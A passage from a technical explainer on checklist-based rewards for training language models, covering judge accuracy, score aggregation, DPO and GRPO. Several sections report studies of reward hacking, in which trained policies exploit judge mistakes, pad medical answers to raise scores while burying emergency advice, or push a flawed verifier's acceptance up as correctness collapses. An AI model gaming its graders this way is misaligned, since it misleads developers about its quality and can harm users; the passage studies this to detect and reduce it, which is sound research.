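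Checklists usually helped in the comparisons, and six of the eight judges were least accurate without one. Some judges did better still when they used a checklist only in doubtful cases. Each judge first compared a pair ten times without a checklist, and was given one only if its answers varied enough. Selective use produced a statistically significant improvement in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist method. For GPT-4o, the improvement was significant with all six methods, but four of the other judges did not improve significantly with any.

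Checklists helped less consistently with single ratings. Selective use brought no significant improvement in any combination. For seven of the eight judges, one way of writing checklists gave the closest agreement with people, another gave the poorest, and using no checklist fell in between. For the eighth, the published table lists the same setting as both best and worst. No way of writing checklists was best for every judge and task.

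Furuhashi and colleagues then removed items one at a time from checklists that had made a judge agree less with the human ratings. About 40% of the items contributed to the disagreement, though most had little effect. They read 204 of the most harmful items and considered over 85% of them reasonable questions.

A likely reason checklists helped less consistently with single ratings is that the human ratings are inconsistent. The single responses came from InFoBench, where the correlation between the expert raters was only 0.353 on the easier prompts and 0.519 on the harder ones. In the data used for the comparisons, annotators agreed more than 90% of the time. When people disagree with each other, it is harder for a checklist to bring a judge's ratings closer to theirs.

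RLCF rates single responses, so it resembles the case where checklists helped less consistently. However, the study doesn't directly test RLCF's scoring method, because RLCF calculates the total from the item scores, whereas the study's judges formed their own overall verdict after reading the items.

### What training does to the judge's errors

Random errors by the judge mostly add noise, but a policy in training learns to produce whatever the judge rewards, including responses it rewards by mistake. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a policy's apparent progress comes from such mistakes.

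One study trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific prompts with checklists from RubricHub, using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which repeatedly samples new responses and rewards each one relative to others for the same prompt. One judge gave yes/no verdicts during training. Three stronger reference judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, later scored the same responses on the same checklists, without affecting the reward. Any difference between the two sets of scores therefore comes from the judges.

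Before training, the researchers compared the verdicts of possible judges with the majority verdict of the reference judges. A false positive is an item that the judge credited but the majority rejected. The table shows false positives as a percentage of all verdicts.

| Judge | Agreement, medicine | False positives, medicine | Agreement, science | False positives, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
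| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 4.4 | 93.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 4.8 | 92.1 | 5.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 5.0 | 90.8 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 10.3 | 75.8 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 37.1 | 67.5 | 31.0 |

Simple agreement makes the weaker judges look better than they are. The reference judges found that the untrained policy satisfied only about a quarter of its medical checklist items and 30% of its scientific ones, by weight. A judge that always answered "no" would therefore agree with them roughly 70% of the time, not far below GPT-4o-mini in science. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) avoids this problem by using balanced accuracy on its benchmark of 2,458 human-labeled verdicts from research and coding tasks. Balanced accuracy averages a judge's accuracy on satisfied and unsatisfied items, so always answering "no" scores 50%.

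Mahmoud and colleagues chose GPT-4o-mini as the weak training judge and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. Every 25 training steps, they calculated what they call the exploitation rate:

ExploitationRate(t) = Σ w · N(t) · J(t) / Σ w · N(t)

The sums run over every item of every evaluation prompt, and w is the item's importance weight. N(t) is 1 if the training judge credits the item at checkpoint t but did not at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. J(t) is 1 if all three reference judges reject the item at checkpoint t, and 0 otherwise. The rate is the weighted share of new credit that all three reference judges reject. If the training judge newly credits eight equally weighted items and all three reference judges reject three of them, the rate is 37.5%.

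Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The reward from the training judge kept climbing, while the reward from the reference judges leveled off. Under the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed about the same rise in medicine under the weak judge.

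The rate covers only new credit, so it can rise because genuine improvements become rarer, even if the policy is not fooling the judge more often. HealthBench, which was not used in training, gives better evidence of harm. Under the weak judge, the policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. (The paper says 25%, but its printed scores give 19%.) Under the strong judge, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that. Mahmoud and colleagues also found that a strong judge reduces reward hacking but does not prevent it when the checklist omits an important failure, which is a separate problem.

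RLCF is probably less vulnerable to growing exploitation, because its judge scores only responses that the policy wrote before training, and never scores behaviors that the policy develops during training. The policy can still learn from errors in the original scores. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test RLCF's judge, so its false-positive rate by this measure is unknown.

### Three ways to fool a judge

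Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave new credit and all three reference judges rejected it. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each error without mentioning the subject matter, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. The errors fell into three groups of similar size:

- **Partial satisfaction (36.0%).** The item has several parts, and the judge accepts a response that meets only some of them. For example, an item might require a recommendation and a warning, and the response gives only the recommendation.
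- **Implicit content treated as explicit (34.6%).** The judge gives credit for a claim or explanation that the response never states, because it seems to follow from the context.
- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The judge accepts a related idea, or a general discussion of the right topic, in place of the specific claim that the item requires.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same for both judges and stayed stable throughout training.

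The judge sometimes answered "yes" when a response met only part of an item, even though the grading prompt said to do so only if the response met every part. This is a practical reason to write atomic items, which have only one part. RLCF's universal requirement is prone to this error because it combines relevance and tone.

### Knowing when to stop

Running three frontier models on every item throughout training is too expensive for many developers, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign that doesn't need a judge. They compared the policy's responses when given both the prompt and the checklist with its responses when given only the prompt. If the policy has learned what the checklist requires, the two sets of responses should be similar.

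At each checkpoint, they gave the policy the prompt and its checklist and sampled ten responses. They then calculated how probable the same policy would find each response with and without the checklist. The self-internalization gap is the average difference:

Δ(t) = average of [ ℓ_prompt(o) − ℓ_cond(o) ]

Here o is a sampled response, ℓ_prompt(o) is its average log-probability per token given only the prompt, and ℓ_cond(o) is the same quantity when the policy also sees the checklist. The gap is normally negative. As it approaches zero, the policy becomes more likely to write the checklist-guided response without seeing the checklist.

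In all four runs, the gap correlated closely with the reward from the reference judges (0.91 to 0.97), and it reached its best value within 100 training steps of the highest reference reward. Under the weak judge, the gap and the reference reward both peaked partway through training. The training judge's own reward kept rising almost to the end, so it could not be used to decide when to stop.

The gap could also close because the checklist-guided responses got worse until they resembled the others. Mahmoud and colleagues checked both weak-judge runs and found that the checklist-guided responses stayed good. In medicine, the untrained policy earned a reference reward of 0.75 when it could see the checklist, while the policy without the checklist stayed below 0.38 throughout training.

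The signal is promising, but it comes from a few runs with one family of policies, and the researchers trained each configuration only once. It also depends on the checklist, since a policy can become very good at satisfying the checklist and still have a fault that no item covers.

### The reference judges are also models

These exploitation rates are accurate only if the reference judges are right. Mahmoud and colleagues call them a stronger reference, not ground truth, and acknowledge that they may share errors with the training judges. Each reference judge agreed with the majority of the other two at least 95% of the time, but all three could still be wrong when they agree.

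The researchers therefore compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. They used macro-F1, which weights a judge's performance on passes and failures equally and has a maximum of 100. The three reference judges scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, matched the experts about as closely, scoring 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

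By this measure, the weak judge is only about 4 to 6 points worse than the strong one, compared with 9 points in medicine and 16 in science when both were measured by agreement with the reference judges. The two measures aren't directly comparable, and the expert test used different checklists and responses from older models. Still, part of the strong judge's advantage may come from sharing the reference judges' scoring tendencies.

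Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates conservative because they count an error only when all three reference judges reject an item. The rates are therefore a lower bound on the errors these models would find, but not necessarily on the errors people would find, because experts sometimes accept an item that all three models reject.

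## How are the item scores combined into one number?

RLCF takes a weighted mean. If s_i is a response's score on item i, from 0 to 100, and w_i is that item's importance weight, the checklist score is

S = Σ w_i · s_i / Σ w_i

The combined score is the weighted sum of the item scores divided by the sum of the weights. Both sums include every item on the list, including the universal requirement. Dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 100 however long the list is.

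*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* defines a checklist so that a response is acceptable only if it meets every requirement, but the mean lets high scores on some items offset a failure on another. Suppose the checklist for the vegan soup recipe has four items, each with a weight of 100: whether the text is a soup recipe, whether the soup is vegan, whether the text has fewer than 200 words, and the universal requirement. A polished recipe that uses chicken stock scores 0 on the vegan item and 100 on the others, for a total of 75. A clumsy vegan recipe that scores 70 on every item totals 70. RLCF would therefore label the chicken recipe "chosen", although it is useless to the person who asked.

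A higher weight on the vegan item would prevent this, but 100 is already the maximum. Longer lists make the problem worse, because each item has a smaller share of the total. On a list of 30 equally weighted items, a response loses only 3.3 points for failing one completely.

### Partial credit or strict credit?

The strict alternative gives a response 1 if it satisfies every item and 0 otherwise. This matches the definition, but a policy may learn very little from it. Suppose a policy satisfies each of ten items 70% of the time, independently. It then satisfies all ten in only about 3% of its responses, so there is an 80% chance that all eight responses in a group score 0 and the policy learns nothing from comparing them. Strict scoring also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly rejects each satisfied item 10% of the time, also independently, a response that satisfies all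 ten items scores 1 only 35% of the time.

The mean avoids both problems by rewarding incomplete responses, but this introduces an error of its own. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, worked out when the exchange is worthwhile. For a list of K equally weighted items, let Y_k be 1 if the response really satisfies item k and 0 if it does not. Then

strict success: S* = Y_1 · Y_2 · … · Y_K

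partial credit: S̄ = (Y_1 + Y_2 + … + Y_K) / K

relaxation gap: Δ = S̄ − S*

In one example, the user sets three rules: write exactly three bullet points, mention Paris, and avoid the word "travel". A response that breaks one rule has a strict success of 0 and partial credit of 2/3, so the gap between the two scores is 2/3. The gap is zero when a response passes every item or none, and widest when it fails a single item on a long list.

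Dash and colleagues treat strict success as the ideal reward. They compare a judge that gives one verdict on the whole response with a judge that gives one on each item, and ask which leads to a training update closer to the ideal. If the judge's errors on different items are independent, the variance of the average verdict over K items is at most 1/(4K), so a longer list gives a steadier reward.

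For a correct response, the checklist is better if the judge recognizes satisfied items at least as reliably as it recognizes correct responses. For an incorrect response, it is better if

(1 − q′ + α′Δ)² + 1/(4K) ≤ 1 − q

Here q is the probability that the judge rejects an incorrect response as a whole, and q′ is the probability that it rejects an unsatisfied item. The term α′ equals p′ + q′ − 1, where p′ is the probability that the judge accepts a satisfied item.

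Dash and colleagues measured these rates on prompts whose constraints code can check exactly. GPT-OSS-20B accepted 87.3% of satisfied items but only 47.7% of correct responses. It rejected 71.7% of unsatisfied items and 66.2% of incorrect responses. (The figure of 47.7% probably understates the judge's ability, because some of the responses it rejected may have had faults that the code did not check.)

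With these rates and a six-item list, the right side of the condition is 0.34. The left side is 0.12 for a response that fails every item and 0.64 for a response that fails only one. The checklist therefore gives the better update for a response that fails badly, but the single verdict is better for a near miss. Near misses probably become more common as a policy improves. However, the analysis leaves out the main attraction of partial credit, which is that it avoids a reward that is nearly always 0.

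How much the checklist helped in training depended on the judge. Dash and colleagues trained Command R7B, a small Cohere model, with GRPO and tested it on IFEval.

| Judge | Checklist | Single verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.2 | 80.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.0 | 85.6 |

The model scored 73.9 before training and 88.9 after training with exact rules as the reward. Splitting the judgement added 3.4 points with the weaker judge and made little difference with the stronger one. If that pattern holds elsewhere, better judges will reduce the need for checklists, but this result comes from one policy on one kind of task.

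The quality of the checklist mattered more than the size of the judge. In shorter runs with the 20B judge, the policy scored 75.1 with checklists written by its untrained version, 82.4 with checklists from DeepSeek-R1, and 85.9 with the true constraints as items. With DeepSeek-R1's checklists, replacing the 20B judge with the 120B one added only 1.6 points.

Dash and colleagues also tried a version in which the policy judges its own responses. Without safeguards, the policy learned to answer "yes" to almost everything, and its IFEval score fell to 55.1. The stabilized version, which reached 77.0, compromises between strict and partial credit by giving 1 to a response that passes every item and β times the fraction passed to any other response. With β at 0.5, a response that passes five items out of six gets 0.42, compared with 0.83 under plain partial credit. Their experiments do not isolate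 the effect of this rule.

### Learning the weights from the responses

In RLCF, the model that writes the checklist also sets the importance weights, before the policy has responded. DIVA (discriminative variance weighting), the method that Cook and colleagues use, sets them afterwards. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) describes DIVA as weighting each item by the variance of its scores across the candidate responses, which favors items that separate them. If eight recipes are all short enough but only four are vegan, the length item gets zero weight and the vegan item gets a large one.

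Cook and colleagues report an 11.8% improvement in win rate for Qwen3-8B on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's. DIVA also outperformed holistic reward models and earlier checklist methods.

However, variance does not measure importance. If all eight recipes contain chicken stock, they all fail the vegan item, so it has no variance and gets no weight, even though it checks for the most serious fault. The reward then ranks the recipes by their other differences and doesn't show that all eight are unacceptable.

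Fixed weights would not teach the policy to leave out the stock either, because an item that every response fails lowers every total by the same amount. But fixed weights would keep the differences between the totals small. RLCF discards pairs that differ too little, so it would be more likely to drop the prompt.

Weighting items by variance can also give too little weight to a rare success worth reinforcing. If one recipe in eight is vegan, the pass/fail verdicts have a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.25 for an item that half the recipes pass. The vegan item would therefore get less than half the weight of the other item, even if that one is trivial.

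Yazdani and colleagues replace the weighted sum altogether. Their method, Rubric Response Theory, borrows from the statistics of educational testing, where a student's answers are evidence of ability. It treats a response's verdicts as evidence about one underlying quality, z. The probability that the response passes item j is

P(pass) = Φ( a_j (z − b_j) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The difficulty b_j is the quality at which a response has an even chance of passing, and the discrimination a_j controls how sharply that chance rises with quality. The reward is the value of z that best explains the whole pattern of passes and failures, given a prior assumption that quality is normally distributed. A separate network predicts a_j and b_j from the prompt and the item's text, and continues to learn from new verdicts during training.

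Two responses with the same number of passes can now receive different rewards. In a test where all items had the same discrimination, the method gave different rewards to 83% of such pairs in medicine and 39% in science.

Yazdani and colleagues found that between 52% and 81% of items received the same verdict for every response in a group. In their model, an item that every response fails can still change the differences between rewards, because failing it can lower a high estimate of quality by more than it lowers a low one. But the policy still has no example of a response that passes the item to learn from.

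Before training, Qwen3.5-4B's responses earned an average of 70.0% of the available points. After training on four datasets, they earned 73.8% with fixed weights, 73.1% with DIVA and 75.5% with Rubric Response Theory. DIVA's result is weaker than the one Cook and colleagues reported, but each method had only one training run. On two other policies, Rubric Response Theory did about as well as fixed weights.

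The method also requires fewer judgments, because it can select the items whose verdicts should be most informative about quality. With half the items judged, it came within 0.1 points of fixed weights with every item judged. It assumes that all the items reflect the same quality, which is doubtful when a prompt has conflicting requirements, such as detail and brevity.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

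These results show how well responses satisfy checklist items, but a policy can satisfy more items and still give worse answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports this for Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO on medical prompts from RubricHub. The additive reward sums the weights of the satisfied items, subtracts any penalties, and divides by the total positive weight.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the policy two scores on HealthBench, coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on the benchmark's prompt-specific criteria, and is the figure researchers usually publish. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether a response states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it.

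Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The average response grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria. Two judges shown pairs of responses without any criteria also preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of the comparisons they decided.

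The researchers think this happens because an additive reward gives an easy item the same credit as a hard one of equal weight. A reminder to drink fluids can add as much to the reward as a correct decision about whether the patient needs emergency care. They tested this before training by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming something from the checklist without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, and adding a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3. A simple paraphrase changed it by 1.1 points, so the reward was barely sensitive to either serious fault.

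Their remedy, ProRubric, divides a checklist of 20 to 30 items into two to five groups, each covering one phase of the task. For an urgent medical question, the phases might be ruling out an emergency, deciding on tests, and deciding where the patient should go. A language model makes the groups once, before training, and rewrites each as a short description. The intended credit for group k is

s̃_k = Π q_i

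where the product runs over the items in the group, and q_i is 1 if the response complies with item i and 0 otherwise. The reward is the weighted mean of the group credits. Satisfying one more item therefore helps only to the extent that the response is likely to satisfy the rest of its group.

Each description ends with a failure clause, which names a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that removes all credit for the group whatever else the response contains. In practice, the judge reads the description and gives one verdict on the group, so no program multiplies separate verdicts. With ProRubric's reward, adding a needless test to an answer lowered its score by 5.8 points.

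### Which change makes the difference?

The researchers then varied one part of the training at a time. Raw-AND uses ProRubric's groups but keeps the original wording of every item. In the holistic variant, which comes from *Rubrics as Rewards*, the judge reads the whole checklist and gives one score from 1 to 10.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
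|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Additive | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Raw-AND | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Holistic | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| Additive, lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Additive, revised weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Additive, KL penalty of 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
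| Additive, KL penalty of 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| ProRubric, KL penalty of 0.01 | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |
| ProRubric, KL penalty of 0.04 | 53.6 | 28.4 | 3,300 |

Raw-AND keeps the wording of the items the same and recovers 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost in additive training. Shortening the responses by 42% recovers only 1.1 points, so verbosity alone does not explain the loss.

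The researchers tripled the weight of critical items, set the weight of formatting and duplicate items to zero, and penalized needless tests, but appropriateness did not improve. This result matters for RLCF, which relies on importance weights to protect the most important requirements.

A KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the model it started from, helps the additive reward only when it is strong enough to prevent most of the learning. The penalty works better with ProRubric. With a penalty of 0.01, the policy keeps almost half of ProRubric's gain in coverage and loses only 6.1 points of appropriateness.

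None of the reinforcement learning variants reaches the untrained model's 54.1, and the closest, at 53.6, has learned little. ProRubric's responses are still more than three times as long as the untrained model's, because the reward is still summed across groups and a response can gain credit by adding material. The untrained model is also an imperfect standard, since its cautious answers miss most of the prompt-specific criteria.

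Ordinary finetuning on example responses did better than training with any of these rewards, reaching 66.3 for appropriateness and about the same coverage as ProRubric. Each example was the one that scored highest on its checklist out of six responses. Using checklists to choose among finished responses may be safer than training a policy to keep raising its checklist score, though the quality of the example responses could also explain the result.

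The holistic variant and a variant that gave partial credit within groups both did as well as ProRubric, so the researchers do not claim that strict grouping is the best rule. In all the successful variants, the judge never scores an item alone and adds that score to a total. This is awkward for checklist methods, because scoring items separately was supposed to be one of their strengths.

The size of the effect also depends on the judge. With Doubao-lite, a model from the same family as the training judge, the loss was 8.2 points of appropriateness instead of 28.1. With GPT-5.6-luna, additive training still did much worse than the alternatives, but raw-AND and the holistic variant scored slightly above ProRubric. On a HealthBench test of agreement with physicians' labels, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62, close to the physicians' own average of 0.65.

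Adding one checklist item about answering the question directly, staying in scope and suiting the user also raised appropriateness, to 34.2 with the additive reward and 43.1 with ProRubric. The item closely resembles RLCF's universal requirement, so RLCF may already be partly protected against the decline in appropriateness. The improvement is also consistent with the rival explanation from Mahmoud and colleagues, who attribute a similar decline to failures that the checklist omits.

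### Why the damage varies by subject

The researchers repeated the comparison in four domains, using four general criteria for appropriateness and 200 prompts in each domain. The table shows the change from the untrained model.

| Domain | Additive | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In medicine, naming an item without discussing it earned 32% as much additional reward as adding real content. The figure was 13% in dialogue, and there was no detectable gain in writing or science. Medicine may be the most affected because a response can satisfy many medical items just by mentioning something. Scientific items often require a derivation, so a mention isn't enough. A policy can still gain reward in science by adding correct material that nobody requested, which makes the answer less focused.

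Changing how the judge combined the items, without rewording them, worked in dialogue as it had in medicine. In science, it recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5, so rewriting the items seems to matter there too. The evidence of harm is also less certain in science, because two judges disagreed when shown pairs of responses without criteria. DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly always preferred the trained policy's response, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 90% of decided comparisons.

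The researchers do not know why writing improves. The domains differ in both their tasks and their checklists, and four domains are too few to separate the effects of the two.

### Items that depend on other items

A sum can also give credit for one item when the response fails another item that the credit depends on. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a response that earns credit for using evidence although its facts are wrong. Penalties can be misapplied in the same way, since a response should lose points for omitting a medical disclaimer only if it gives medical advice. Lv and colleagues call this false credit propagation, and it can make the total misleading even when the judge is right about each item.

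Their method, GEAR, uses a language model to identify which items depend on which others, before training begins. It then reduces an item's score when the response probably fails an item on which it depends:

q̂_i = p_i · Π [ q̂_j + (1 − q̂_j) · λ_ji ]

Here p_i is the judge's score for item i, from 0 to 1, and the product runs over the items j that item i depends on. The factor λ_ji is the share of credit that remains if item j fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when item i applies only if item j holds. For example, if the judge gives a response 0.9 for using evidence and 0.2 for factual accuracy, and accuracy is a strong prerequisite for using evidence, the evidence score falls to 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2), or about 0.32.

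Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three ways of combining the same items and averaged the results over medical, writing and legal benchmarks. The model scored 72.6 when trained with GEAR, 66.4 with the ordinary sum, and 64.0 with hard gating, which removes all of an item's credit when a prerequisite fails.

Hard gating did worse than the sum here, but ProRubric's stricter grouping did better. A likely reason is that hard gating acts on separate verdicts, so one mistaken "no" removes the credit for every item that depends on it, while ProRubric's judge considers the items in a group together. The benchmarks also differ, and Lv and colleagues did not measure appropriateness on held-out physician criteria.

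Writing the conditions into the items and using an ordinary sum gives much of GEAR's benefit. When Lv and colleagues did this, the average over two policies rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. Two annotators judged that 91.7% of a sample of the dependencies GEAR used were valid, but the audit did not measure how many dependencies GEAR missed. GEAR also cannot restore a requirement that the checklist leaves out.

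## How do checklist scores become preference data and change the model?

RLCF reduces the two checklist scores for each prompt to a label marking the better response, then trains the policy on these labels. Most other methods use the score itself as a reward. Of the nineteen methods in Shan and Shao's overview, nine use GRPO or an extension of it, and only three, including RLCF, use DPO or an extension.

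### From two responses to one label

RLCF samples two responses to each prompt from the untrained policy, with a temperature of 1.3 and a top-p of 0.9. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. A temperature above 1 makes unlikely tokens come up more often. A top-p of 0.9 limits the draw to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to 90%. The high temperature makes the two responses more likely to differ, but it also makes some of them incoherent, which is probably why the Spanish translation in the first section broke into several languages. The policy learns little from a pair with such a response except to avoid gibberish.

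Once both responses have a score on every item, RLCF finds the largest gap between them on any single item:

d = max over i of | s_i(A) − s_i(B) |

The filter keeps the 40% of pairs with the largest d. If all 130,000 prompts produce a pair, about 52,000 remain. The filter uses single items, while the "chosen" and "rejected" labels depend on the weighted total.

The two can disagree. For example, a tenant might ask for friendly instructions for bleeding a radiator that include a warning about hot water.

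| Item | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the steps clearly | 100 | 95 | 70 |
| Warns about hot water | 80 | 40 | 90 |
| Has a friendly tone | 50 | 90 | 80 |
| Universal requirement | 100 | 85 | 80 |
| Checklist score | | 77.9 | 79.4 |

Response A scores higher on three of the four items, but B's total is 1.5 points higher, so RLCF labels B "chosen". If a gap of 50 points is enough to put a pair in the top 40%, the filter keeps this pair because of the warning, even though the totals are almost equal.

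### The DPO loss

DPO starts from the objective in the first section, which rewards good responses and penalizes movement away from a reference model. For the policy that maximizes this objective,

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on x

A policy's own probabilities therefore imply a reward for every response. DPO assumes that the probability of one response being preferred to another depends on the difference between their rewards. The last term is the same for both responses, so it cancels, and no separate reward model is necessary. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) gives the resulting loss, which training tries to make as small as possible:

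L = −E[ log σ( β · log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β · log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ]

- x is the prompt, y_w the chosen ("winning") response and y_l the rejected ("losing") one.
- π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the policy in training gives to the whole response y.
- π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before training.
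- σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1.
- β is a positive constant. A larger β holds the policy closer to the reference model.
- E is the average over all the pairs.

A gradient step on this loss raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The step's strength is proportional to β · σ(−h), where h is the whole difference inside σ. At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so h is 0 and σ(−h) is 0.5. As the policy shifts toward the chosen response, h grows and the step weakens, with σ(−h) falling to 0.12 when h reaches 2. If the policy instead shifts toward the rejected response and h falls to −2, σ(−h) rises to 0.88.

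The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses, so it can fall even when the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the likelihood of the rejected one falls faster. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) adds a second term to its DPO loss that directly raises the probability of the chosen response, which counteracts that drop.

RLCF trains for two epochs, or passes through the data, in batches of 1,024. With 52,000 pairs, that comes to only about 100 updates.

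### What the label leaves out

The loss contains no scores, so the size of B's lead doesn't affect it. A pair whose totals differed by 80 points would start with the same push as this one.

The size of the lead matters because the judge is noisy. Suppose each averaged item score has a standard error of 4 points, as in the earlier calculation for 25 samples, and the errors are independent. The difference between the two totals then has a standard error of about 2.9 points. If B's true lead is 1.5 points, the judge would put A ahead about 30% of the time. The 50-point gap on the warning is almost certainly real, but the label depends on the difference between the totals, which is much less certain.

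The label also omits why B was preferred. B won because of its warning, but DPO makes all of B's text more likely and all of A's less likely, including A's clearer explanation. Over thousands of pairs, these side effects may partly cancel, since clear explanations should usually be in the preferred response.

Finally, a pair cannot correct a failure that both responses share, as with the chicken stock in the earlier recipe example. If neither response tells the tenant to turn off the heating first, B is chosen whether or not the checklist has an item for this, so the pair cannot teach the policy to mention the heating.

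### Does the filter explain the gains?

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* tests whether RLCF's success depends on its filter. It compares filtering by the largest gap on a single item with filtering by the difference in total score. The total-score filter would probably remove the radiator pair. When Viswanathan and colleagues discarded 20% or 40% of the pairs, the choice of filter made almost no difference on FollowBench or InFoBench. Results fell sharply on both benchmarks with either filter when they discarded 90%.

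Viswanathan and colleagues conclude that the gains probably come from the checklist scores rather than from how they select pairs. They also suggest that training benefits from some "harder" pairs, whose responses are closer in quality. The first conclusion is reasonable, especially because their reward-model baselines also kept only the 40% of pairs with the largest differences in reward.

The policy may have done worse at 90% because it trained on much less data, whatever the difficulty of the pairs. Discarding 90% of 130,000 pairs leaves 13,000, enough for only about 25 updates with the same batch size and number of epochs. A comparison with 13,000 randomly selected pairs would help to separate the effect of having less data from the effect of difficulty.

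### Using the score as a reward

GRPO skips the label. It compares each response's score with the average for its group, which gives the response's advantage:

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / s_r

Here r_i is the reward for response i, r̄ is the group's mean reward, and s_r is its standard deviation. Leaving out two terms that limit how far the policy moves, *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) writes the objective as

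J = E[ (1/n) · Σ ( π_θ(y_i|x) / π_old(y_i|x) ) · A_i ]

where n is the size of the group and π_old is the policy that produced the responses. A gradient step makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The updated policy then writes new responses, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the policy writes two more answers to the tenant, C with a checklist score of 88.0 and D with 62.7. The group's mean is 77.0 and its standard deviation is 9.1.

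| Response | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A | 77.9 | 0.10 |
| B | 79.4 | 0.26 |
| C | 88.0 | 1.21 |
| D | 62.7 | −1.57 |

GRPO slightly raises the probabilities of A and B by almost the same amount, whereas DPO would lower A's probability. Most of the training signal comes from C and D, where the differences in score are large.

Dividing by the standard deviation can undo this benefit. If the group contained only A and B, their advantages would be −1 and +1, as they would be for any two unequal scores. A group whose scores span 3 points can produce the same advantages as one whose scores span 30, so the judge's random errors can have a large effect when the responses are equally good. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, so the advantages in the group of two would be −0.75 and +0.75, which reflects the small gap between the scores.

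Responses in a larger group are also more likely to differ on a given item. If the policy mentions turning off the heating in one response out of ten, a pair has an 18% chance of including one response that mentions it and one that doesn't. A group of eight has a 57% chance of including both kinds. This helps only if the checklist has an item about the heating.

*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model for clinical inquiry with a checklist score as the GRPO reward. The judge marks each item as satisfied or not, and the reward is the weighted fraction satisfied. The judge also sees reference responses from other models, shuffled among the policy's own so that it cannot tell them apart. The references help with judging but do not count toward the group's mean.

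### When the policy can keep searching

In RLCF, the judge scores responses before training begins, but in GRPO it keeps scoring new responses during training. If it mistakenly gives a few of them high scores, the policy can learn to produce more responses of that kind, which the judge then rewards again.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives an extreme example from a small experiment with GRPO and a flawed verifier. During training, the share of the model's test answers that the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. This took only 320 sampled responses, and all five repetitions showed the same pattern. More than half of the accepted answers were wrong before training, so the policy did not have to discover the flaw. The experiment did not use checklists, but Mahmoud and colleagues saw a milder version when they trained with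 a weak checklist judge.

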